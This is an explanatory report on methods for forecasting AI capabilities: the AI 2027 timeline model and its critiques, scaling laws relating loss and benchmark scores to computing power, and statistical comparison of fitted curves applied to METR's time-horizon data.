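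*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the computational physicist titotal, examines the model's code and works out the formula for the shrinking doubling times, which the forecasters had described in words. With d = 0.9 and D = 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. After that the formula breaks down, and it returns a complex number for 2030. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

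Shrinking doubling times also make a forecast less sensitive to disagreement about the target. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland thought it would need ten years, which is eighty times longer. Leaving out the research speed-up, these targets are 45 and 73 months away on an exponential. They are 29 and 37 months away, a difference of eight months, if each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (d = 0.9).

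titotal objected most strongly that the forecasters had fixed d at 0.9 in every simulation, without a stated reason or any allowance for uncertainty. To show how little the data constrain the choice, titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points. One had doublings that shrank by about 8 per cent each time, and the other was quadratic in the log horizon. The two fits were almost equally good. By 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

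The model's second method had a similar problem with a logistic curve. It forecast when AI systems would score 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, on METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. As titotal pointed out, all of those ceilings are above the target, and with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never reach it. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the fitted curve had already nearly levelled off. The simulation used dates that the two forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the fitted curve, though Lifland said the curve had informed their choices.

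### The reply and the AI Futures Model

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) agrees that many different curves fit the past data and that the forecasters' thinking on superexponential growth had been underdeveloped. But after more work, the forecasters concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45 per cent.

They also answered the objection about nanoseconds. They argued that how easy the next doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling time. A system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would then have a first doubling time of about 16 years, and the forecast would no longer be absurd. The answer is sound, but it means that a forecaster can't vary the starting horizon and the doubling time independently, for example by drawing each at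 random in a simulation.

The critique also uncovered a bug. Research speed was supposed to rise from 1.1 times normal at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrived. titotal ran the formula backwards and found it implied that AI had slowed research to about 0.6 times normal speed in 2022. The code interpolated the speed itself, but Lifland had meant it to interpolate the speed minus 1. Halfway to the superhuman coder, this gave a speed of 3.06 instead of 1.87. Fixing the bug alone delayed the forecast by nine months. All the corrections together moved the model's median, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. They also worsened the exponential's fit to the past and improved the superexponential's, so that the superexponential now fitted better. Lifland called this luck because nobody had tested it before publication.

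The group's next model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, treats the time horizon as a function of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Here d measures how much less effective compute each doubling needs than the one before, and Lifland's median is 0.92. Using median settings, the AI Futures Project estimated that the superhuman coder would arrive in December 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 date from the *AI 2027* model with shrinking doublings. About two years of that difference came from a smaller effect of AI on research speed, and the rest came from slower growth in inputs, limits on compute for experiments, and revised parameters.

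The new model is very sensitive to d. When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential with a pure exponential and kept his other settings, his forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. On the model's public website, a LessWrong contributor raised d from 0.92 to 1 in the default settings. The forecast for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work, moved from July 2034 to after 2045. With parameters tuned to produce the *AI 2027* story, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moved superintelligence from December 2027 to November 2034.

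The other main parameter, the current doubling time, can at least be measured. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut his to 4.5, after METR published its new task suite and results for newer models. With d = 0.92, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 means the horizon becomes infinite in 50 months instead of 69. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he also lowered the horizon it would need from three years to one.

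Lifland set d mostly by judgement. He estimated how hard doublings would be at different task lengths, without knowing which d his answers implied, and then looked for the d that matched them best. His estimates didn't fit the formula well, because he expects doublings to become much easier only once tasks take weeks or months, whereas a constant d makes each doubling easier than the last from the start. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was as simple. He also gave some weight to past data, and a d of 0.7 fitted the past poorly. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, the host asked whether someone with other intuitions could just as legitimately place the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland said this problem was unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on how to extend.

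### Whether the horizon can become infinite

Lifland now thinks there is about a 90 per cent chance that time horizons grow superexponentially with effective compute. His main reason is that AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, an argument the METR note also found merit in. The argument holds if developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute.

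Titotal finds an infinite horizon implausible because, taken literally, it means AI can do tasks that would take people infinite time, and people could accomplish a great deal in a very long but finite time. The original *AI 2027* write-up had raised the more technical doubt that METR's measure depends on how often AI succeeds, not on whether it succeeds more often than people. If an AI system's success rate keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer, its horizon stays finite even if it beats people at every length. Suppose an AI system makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work, which survival analysis calls a constant hazard. Its 80 per cent horizon is then about 0.22 divided by that rate, so doubling the horizon requires halving the error rate, and only an error rate of zero makes the horizon infinite.

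Lifland has since answered that a fast enough system can make repeated attempts. Human coders working 100 times as fast could attempt a task 100 times in the time allowed. If they could recognise a correct result, a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt would let them succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. Correct results are easiest to recognise in work with automatic tests, and much harder to recognise when a researcher has to judge whether a new direction is promising.

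Even if Lifland is right, the argument shows only that growth must become superexponential at some point. It doesn't show that this has begun, or give a value for d.

### Whether long tasks need fewer new skills

A related argument does bear on the value of d. Lifland argues that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires being a little better at planning, breaking down problems and correcting mistakes. Those skills carry over between long tasks, and a system uses them many times within each one, so improving them should lengthen the horizon quickly. According to the original model's documentation, going from one week to one year might be twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9 to the sixth power is about a half, so the estimate matches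 d = 0.9.

titotal doubts this even for people. An amateur with tutorials might manage a week-long job, but a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. For AI the gap could be larger, because developers have far more examples of short tasks to train on than of long ones. If so, each doubling could need more effective compute than the last, and d would be above 1. Neither side has measurements to support its view. A plot of task difficulty against human working time could supply them, but the one that Nguyen and Fithian drew from METR's results stops at tasks of about 30 hours.

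Greenblatt takes a position between the two. He expects superexponential growth to make a big difference eventually, but little before AI systems reach an 80 per cent horizon of one month. He thinks people need new skills to go from tasks of a day or a week to tasks of several months, but few more to go from months to years, and that AI will reach the point where it needs few new skills later than people do. In August 2025 he expected horizons to double about every 170 days. He gave a 10 to 15 per cent chance that superexponential growth would make doublings average twice that speed before the one-month mark, while Kokotajlo gave about 35 per cent. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 110 days, is shorter than Greenblatt expected, but either superexponential growth or a steeper exponential would explain it.

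### Faster research and slower inputs

AI can also bend the trend upwards by speeding up AI research. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates to calculate that progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a median estimate that, after AI takes over AI research completely, software progress would at first be eight times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32. It gives a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would then keep accelerating.

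Faster research doesn't by itself make growth superexponential, because discoveries also get harder to find. The *AI 2027* model left this out, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software improved twice as fast indefinitely. The later AI Futures Model gives a different result with Lifland's median settings. Once AI has fully automated research, if only its judgement about which experiments to run is improving, each doubling of its contribution to research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38 per cent of simulations. In the rest, growth in computing power can still keep overall progress accelerating.

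Slower growth in inputs would bend the trend downwards. The AI Futures Project lists limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. Lifland told AXRP that Anthropic had been roughly tripling its research staff each year, which can't continue into the 2030s. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected that reinforcement learning, one source of recent gains, would also contribute less. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for it, but once it takes up most of their training budget, that computing power can grow only as fast as the budget does.

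Slower growth in inputs can hide the fact that doublings are getting easier when capability is plotted over calendar time. If each doubling of the time horizon needs 8 per cent less growth in effective compute than the last, and effective compute grows 8 per cent more slowly during each doubling than during the last, the two effects cancel and METR's chart shows a straight line. After seven doublings, effective compute would be growing at 56 per cent of its original rate, but the horizon would still be doubling at the same intervals.

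## Curves for capability against computing power

A calendar trend combines two things: how fast developers add computing power, and how much their models improve in response. Scaling laws describe the response on its own, which a forecaster needs if spending is about to change pace. The most common one relates training loss to computing power:

L(C) = L0 + a × C^(−b)

In the formula L(C) = L0 + a × C^(−b), C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and L(C) is the loss at the end of it. The term a × C^(−b) is the part of the loss that more computing power can remove. Its size depends on a, and b sets how fast it shrinks as C grows. With b = 0.18, every tenfold increase in C cuts this term by about a third. L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. It is above zero because language isn't fully predictable. For example, no model can predict with certainty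 which word a document will start with.

Forecasters have to estimate the floor from runs that end well above it. Suppose a developer's runs use from 1 to 100 units of computing power. The table shows three curves that fit these runs but have different floors.

| Floor | Curve | Loss at 1 unit | At 10 | At 100 | At 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.8 + 0.8 × C^(−0.18) | 2.60 | 2.33 | 2.15 | 1.90 |
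| 1.5 | 1.5 + 1.09 × C^(−0.115) | 2.59 | 2.34 | 2.14 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 2.582 × C^(−0.0415) | 2.58 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 1.60 |

Within the data, the curves are never more than 0.02 apart, which is less than 1 per cent of the loss. At a thousand times the computing power the data covers, they are up to 0.30 apart. A model with a loss of 1.90 is on average as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between 6.7 equally likely ones, compared with 5 for a model with a loss of 1.60. The floor also determines which losses are possible. With a floor of 1.5, the developer reaches a loss of 1.79 at 100,000 units, but with a floor of 1.8 no amount of computing power is enough.

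### The Kaplan and Hoffmann scaling laws

Training a language model takes about C = 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights (the numbers in the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (text fragments) in the training data. With C fixed, a developer has to choose between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow as C^0.5. If C grows a hundredfold, Kaplan's rule gives a model 29 times as large and 3.5 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann's gives ten times as much of each.

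Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann's team then used its own rule to train a model called Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained with similar amounts of computing power.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 900 training runs to find what caused the gap. It reproduces Kaplan's result on two datasets, then corrects one choice at a time.

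| Stage | Exponent for model size | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84–0.86 | 0.998–0.999 |
| Count the operations in the last layer | 0.70–0.71 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.993–0.994 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.998–0.999 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.50–0.52 | 0.997–0.998 |

Kaplan's team left out the computation in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction. This understates the size of large models by about 10 per cent and that of the smallest by about 90 per cent. The team also gave every model an equally long warmup, the opening phase of training when developers gradually raise the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights. Small models therefore needed extra data just to get through the warmup, so data requirements seemed to grow slowly with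 the computing budget, which pushed up the exponent for model size. Hoffmann's team had suspected that the cause was the way the learning rate declines later in training, but correcting this only moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57.

R², the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, was at least 0.993 at every stage. Kaplan's set-up produced an almost perfect straight line with the wrong slope, so the high R² did not reveal the error.

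Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They used Hoffmann's fitted formula to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's size range, from about 800 weights to 1.6 billion. Like Kaplan's team, they left the embeddings, the table that converts tokens into numbers, out of the weight count. A power law fitted to the simulated results had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. With embeddings left out, the true relation isn't a power law at small sizes, but it looks like one over a limited range.

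Kaplan's team fitted loss without a floor and found that it falls as C^(−0.057), where C is computing power. Hoffmann's formula has a floor, and the loss above it falls as C^(−0.155) or C^(−0.178), depending on who fits it. Pearce and Song left the floor and the embeddings out of Hoffmann's formula, used only small models, and got an exponent of −0.066 to −0.069, which is closer to Kaplan's. The curve without a floor fits well over that range of model sizes.

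The loss floor is still uncertain. Hoffmann's team estimated it at 1.693, while Epoch AI's reanalysis of the same work put it at 1.817. If developers divide computing power optimally, both versions of the curve give a loss of 2.55 at 10^20 operations. At 10^25 operations, 17 times what Chinchilla used, Hoffmann's version gives 1.84 and Epoch's gives 1.91. Under Epoch's version, reaching 1.84 would take about 5,000 times as many operations as reaching 1.91.

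In later tests, Hoffmann's formula predicted less accurately far beyond the fitted runs. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), its predictions deteriorated when the largest held-out run used 50 times as much computing power as the largest fitted run, and they got worse as the gap widened. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a rival formula. When both were fitted to a full grid of model sizes and data amounts, the rival had about half the error within the fitted range but almost the same error far outside it. When both were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the rival's error far outside the fitted range was about a sixth of that of Hoffmann's formula. A formula that fits better can therefore extrapolate better, but the choice of runs to fit matters as much as the choice of formula.

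### Broken scaling laws

A power law is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, once the floor has been subtracted. Some measured curves bend instead. A small model learning to add four-digit numbers, for instance, improves slowly with more training examples and then suddenly much faster. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break it is

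L(C) = L0 + a × C^(−b) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c × f)

The break is at d. Far below d, the last bracket is close to 1, so the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent b. Far above d, the bracket shrinks as (C/d)^(−c), so the exponent becomes b + c. The parameter f sets how gradual the change is. Each additional break adds another bracket with three more parameters.

With enough breaks, the broken law can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues therefore fitted it and four simpler formulas to smaller runs and tested their predictions on larger ones. The broken law had the smallest error on 69 per cent of image-classification tasks and 75 per cent of language tasks, compared with 14 and 10 per cent for the next best formula. In most of these tests, though, the fitted points already included the region around a break.

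In the addition task, the break came at about 415 training examples, and Caballero and colleagues could extrapolate accurately only with runs of at least 720 examples. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had repeated every run infinitely often, and still needed data up to 415. This is because the bracket in the formula has almost no effect until close to a sharp break. With f = 0.1 and c = 2, it lowers the removable loss by only 0.02 per cent at half the distance to the break, but at twice the distance the removable loss is a quarter of what the first power law predicts. With a gradual break (f = 1), the bracket has already cut the removable loss by more than half at the halfway point, so the bend starts to show in the data before the break. Caballero and colleagues conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the data.

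### From loss to benchmark scores

A forecaster who wants to know what models can do needs a second link, from loss to a score on some task. One approach uses two fitted curves, one from computing power to loss and another from loss to score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared this with fitting the score directly to computing power. Their direct formula is

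−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, after an adjustment for guessing. If ten times the computing power halves −log Q, a score of 6 per cent rises to 25, then 50, 71 and 84 per cent with each tenfold increase. The formula therefore produces an S-curve with only two parameters.

A team at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion weights and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted each approach to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger.

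| Approach | R² on the fitted runs | Average error on the larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 0.986 | 2.0% |
| Direct broken law, one break | 0.993 | 2.7% |
| Two curves, straight line from loss to score | 0.943 | 6.7% |
| Two curves, logistic from loss to score | 0.974 | 6.4% |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors of the two-curve approach to compounding, since any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. The broken law fitted best but predicted slightly worse than the simpler power law. In a separate comparison, each of these two direct formulas was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the evidence for preferring one is weak. Both predicted well over less than one order of magnitude of computing power. The power law assumes that a model with unlimited computing power would get every question right, although some benchmarks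 contain mislabelled questions.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's loss is enough to predict its score. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models trained with repeated or paraphrased data all fell on a single curve from loss to benchmark performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites studies in which models with the same loss had quite different scores, and in which translations got worse while loss kept falling. These results are compatible if the relationship between loss and score holds among models with similar training but changes with the training recipe or the task. Krajewski and colleagues saw such a change when they trained on general web text alone, and performance on code and mathematics fell to chance.

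Such curves also predict further ahead on some tasks than on others. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) predicted how often the largest model in a family would solve school mathematics problems, using only smaller or less trained models from the same family. Predictions were reliable only if the fit included models within about a factor of 30 to 100 of the target's computing power. The fitted curve levelled off at a success rate of roughly 14 per cent with one attempt per problem, but the plateau disappeared with a hundred attempts. A forecaster who looked only at single attempts would have mistaken an effect of the test conditions for a limit on the models' ability.

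### Reinforcement learning and computing power at time of use

Recent models also depend on computing power spent after this initial training. Developers increased the amount used for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted the share of mathematics problems solved, R, with an S-curve in the logarithm of computing power:

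R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the point at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. Khatri and colleagues chose this form because power-law fits were less stable. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time in one run, and the run followed it up to 100,000 hours. A larger model followed its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 hours.

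A test at two or three times the fitted range can't establish that the curve levels off. Suppose B is 1, the data end at C_mid, and a straight line in the logarithm of computing power is tangent to the S-curve there. At twice the computing power, the line and the S-curve both predict 67 per cent of the total gain. At eight times, the line predicts 102 per cent and the S-curve 89 per cent. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes runs that mostly covered the early part of the curve, where the researchers replaced the S-curve with a linear approximation. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived both forms as local approximations to one model of learning, in which training changes how often an AI system picks each strategy it already has. How well the fitted curves predicted later training depended on the training data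 and the subject of the test.

Fitted ceilings also depend on training technique. When Khatri and colleagues ran the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A ceiling estimated before that change would have been too low for reinforcement learning in general, though accurate for the old recipe.

Computing power at time of use is the amount a finished model uses on a task. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures its effect with Elo ratings, the system used to compare chess players, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a system makes ten independent attempts and keeps the best, the odds that it beats a single attempt are ten to one, so every tenfold increase in computing power used this way adds exactly 400 points. An agent that gains fewer points than this by working longer would do better to start again several times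 and keep the best result. Researchers fitted a log-sigmoid curve to raw scores on another benchmark, EdgeBench, but that method has no such reference line. The curve can flatten because the agent has run out of ideas or because its score is near the top of the scale.

### Rebuilding the calendar trend

To return to dates, a forecaster multiplies the growth of inputs by the response to them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for METR's measure. Their input is effective compute, whose growth has two parts:

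growth of horizon = response × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the horizon grows by about 0.45 per cent when effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows by 1 per cent. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments, so algorithmic efficiency grows by about 0.95 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the computing power spent on experiments. If experiments and training each keep a fixed share of total computing power, the horizon grows 0.45 × 1.95, or about 0.88, times as fast as computing power. The horizon then doubles every 6.8 months if computing power quadruples every year, and every 13.6 months if computing power only doubles every year.

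The estimate of how the time horizon responds to training compute comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. On logarithmic axes, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, with some levelling off at the top. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them on METR's tasks.

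Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing power, which follows the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. On that path, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80 per cent success, they reach it seven years later than if the trend continues. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown.

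The model treats computing power as the only limit on finding better algorithms, so it leaves out the possibility that AI itself speeds up research. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of computing power would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the seven months that the model was built on. If the horizon still responds to computing power as the model assumes, research computing power would have to be growing almost twice as fast as before to explain the faster doubling. The rapid expansion of reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference, because the model treats all training compute alike, and AI's help with research may explain more of it.

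### When changing the axis helps

As long as computing power grows at a constant percentage rate, its logarithm is a straight line over time, so every curve against computing power has an equivalent curve against time. For example, a power law in computing power is an exponential in time. Both give the same forecast, and release dates cannot show which is the better description.

Forecasting computing power first is worth the extra step when the growth of inputs changes, because the result then differs from a forecast based on the calendar trend. A company's published spending plans, or estimates of how fast chips and power supplies can grow, then provide information about capability that the calendar trend doesn't include. Measuring how capability responds to computing power also adds a new kind of evidence, because a developer can train models of several sizes with the same methods and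 compare them directly.

Even with the extra step, a forecaster must choose a curve. The forecast for 2033 assumes that the response stays constant, which makes the horizon a power law of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve on which the response declines as models grow. It accounted for 97 per cent of the variation within model families, compared with 95 per cent for the power law. On this curve, the slowdown in computing power delays a one-week horizon by seven years, compared with two on the power law. In Lifland and colleagues' model, the response usually rises instead.

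Effective compute is also harder to measure than a release date. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute could be growing between about 8-fold and 150-fold a year.

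## Comparing how well the curves fit

Forecasters usually start narrowing down the candidate curves by scoring how well each one fits the measurements. The basic quantity is the likelihood, L, the probability that a fitted curve assigns to the data. A curve with more parameters can bend closer to the data, noise included, so a fair comparison needs a penalty for each parameter. The two most common scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

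AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. Lower scores are better. With eight or more observations, BIC has a larger penalty than AIC.

Cao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of the combination of low-dose nivolumab with triple metronomic chemotherapy*, fitted survival curves to a trial group of 76 patients with advanced head and neck cancer. Two of the curves scored as follows.

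| Curve | k | −2 ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 302.37 | 304.37 | 306.70 |
| Weibull | 2 | 299.87 | 303.87 | 308.53 |

The Weibull's extra parameter lowers −2 ln L by 2.5. That is slightly more than AIC's penalty of 2 but less than BIC's penalty of 4.3 (ln 76), so the Weibull has the better AIC and the exponential has the better BIC.

AIC and BIC can rank the curves differently because they estimate different things. AIC estimates which curve would best predict new observations from the same process, without assuming that any candidate is true. BIC estimates which candidate is most probably the true one, which makes most sense if the true curve is among the candidates.

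### Leaving one observation out

Cross-validation tests prediction directly. In the leave-one-out version, an analyst removes one observation, fits the curve to the rest and checks how much probability the curve gives to the missing observation. The analyst does this for every observation in turn and adds up the results:

LOO = Σ ln p(yᵢ | all observations except yᵢ)

Leave-one-out cross-validation fits a curve without each observation in turn, then adds up the log probability densities that the fits give to the omitted observations. A higher score is better. Suppose five AI systems, released at equal intervals, have time horizons of 1, 2, 6, 8 and 16 hours. Without the 6-hour system, an exponential fits the other four exactly and predicts 4 hours for the missing one, which is 0.58 doublings too low. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the curve itself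 is taken as certain, this observation adds −0.91 to the score. A perfect prediction would add −0.23.

The prediction of 4 hours used data from two later systems, which a forecaster wouldn't have. In *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid*, Aki Vehtari (2018) warns that leave-one-out is a poor guide to how well a model extrapolates into the future. He adds that the same assumptions apply to AIC, which is mathematically close to leave-one-out. BIC uses the same likelihood, so all three scores measure performance inside the observed range.

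Extra parameters increase the error of an extrapolation much more than the error within the record. Suppose a forecaster has 15 evenly spaced systems whose noise has a standard deviation of half a doubling, and fits both a straight line and a quadratic to the logarithm of their horizons. In the middle of the record, the standard error is 0.13 doublings for the line and 0.19 for the quadratic. If the forecaster extends both curves by the full length of the record, the standard errors grow to 0.64 and 3.3 doublings, or factors of about 1.6 and 10. AIC adds 2 points for the quadratic's extra parameter however far ahead the forecast goes.

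Small differences in score are also unreliable. In *Cross-validation FAQ*, Vehtari (2020) treats a LOO difference below 4 points as small and recommends comparing larger ones with their standard error. Since LOO is roughly AIC divided by −2, the AIC gap between Cao and colleagues' two curves is about a quarter of a LOO point. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) found that the usual standard error can be too small when there are few observations or when the models make similar predictions. When the predictions are similar, collecting more data doesn't always fix the problem.

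Vehtari and Bockting (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, compared four models of the energy content of milk in 17 primate species, a dataset about as small as the record of leading AI systems. The best model scored 3.1 to 3.7 points higher than the others, and the standard calculation gave each of the others at least a 95 per cent chance of being worse. Doubling the standard errors as a precaution cut those chances to between 80 and 92 per cent. They concluded that there was no practical difference in predictive performance.

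### Detecting a ceiling

The logistic curve is H = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling. Let x be the exponential that it follows at the start, K × e^(r(t − m)). Then e^(−r(t − m)) equals K/x, and the logistic becomes

H = x / (1 + x/K)

When the exponential reaches a tenth of the logistic's ceiling, the logistic is only 9 per cent lower than the exponential. That gap is far smaller than the usual error bar in METR (2026), which is a factor of two either way.

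A forecaster doesn't know the early exponential and has to fit one to the whole record, so a slightly slower exponential can account for part of the flattening. Suppose the true curve is logistic and 11 systems are spaced one doubling time of the early exponential apart, with noise that gives each a 95 per cent interval of a factor of two either way. The table compares the true curve with the best-fitting exponential, leaving aside chance variation from the noise.

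| Early exponential at the latest system, as a multiple of the ceiling | Logistic falls below it by | Advantage of the logistic in −2 ln L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 67% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 80% | 6.0 |

The logistic's ceiling is an extra parameter, which adds a penalty of 2 under AIC and 2.4 under BIC. Even a useless parameter gains back about 1 point on average by fitting noise. If the true trend is logistic, the two curves therefore score about the same when it is halfway to its ceiling, and before then the exponential usually scores better even though it is wrong. Forecasters should therefore expect the exponential to score better early on, whether or not there is a ceiling.

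The 6-point advantage appears two doubling times after the halfway mark, when the logistic has reached 80 per cent of its ceiling. At METR's original pace of seven months per doubling, that takes 14 months.

### Moss's reanalysis of METR's data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, replaced METR's two-stage method with a single Bayesian model of all the task results. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for each unknown before the data are taken into account, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. In Moss's model, the chance that an AI system passes a task depends on the system's ability and the task's difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, as in METR's formula, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Ability follows a trend over release dates, with a random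 deviation for each system.

Moss tried four curves for the ability trend: a straight line, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially, a quadratic, a power law that can speed up or slow down, and a saturating S-curve. The newest system in the data was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. For each curve, the table gives the average date, with its 95 per cent interval, when the 50 per cent horizon reaches one month and when it reaches 125 years. The AI Futures Project has used the 125-year figure for an Automated Coder.

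| Trend in ability | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The four LOO scores differed by at most about 6 points, which is above Vehtari's threshold but is weak evidence for choosing between a forecast of November 2027 and a forecast of never. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result, was 0.067 for every curve.

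LOO may also test the wrong part of a model like this one. Vehtari pointed out that when each group has many observations, leaving out a single observation mostly tests the model within groups. Here the groups are AI systems. If an analyst removes one task result, the system's other results still show how capable it is, so the trend over time hardly affects the prediction. Removing all of a system's results would test the trend, and removing every system released after a given date would test the forecast.

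Moss also tried a trend that becomes infinite on a finite date. The data barely moved the posterior for that date from the prior, so a forecast from this curve would mostly repeat the forecaster's starting assumption. Priors may matter for the other curves too. Moss had AI coding tools choose the priors, judged them reasonable, and did not test how much the results depend on them.

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, replied that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best, and that the other shapes would fit poorly. When Moss refitted the curves to all the data, the largest difference in their scores shrank to about 3 points. However, the data from older systems showed a bend shortly before Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no single smooth curve fitted it well.

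Korenblit, a data science student, later added a trend with one break in early 2024, after which ability rose about eight times as fast. This trend got 64 per cent of the weight when Korenblit combined it with a straight line, but the two fitted the data almost equally well.

### The dispute over 80 per cent success

Moss also claimed that METR overstates horizons at 80 per cent success by a factor of about ten. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI. In Moss's model, a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. A system that passes a typical one-hour task 80 per cent of the time might therefore pass a random one-hour task much less often, because the hardest tasks lower the average.

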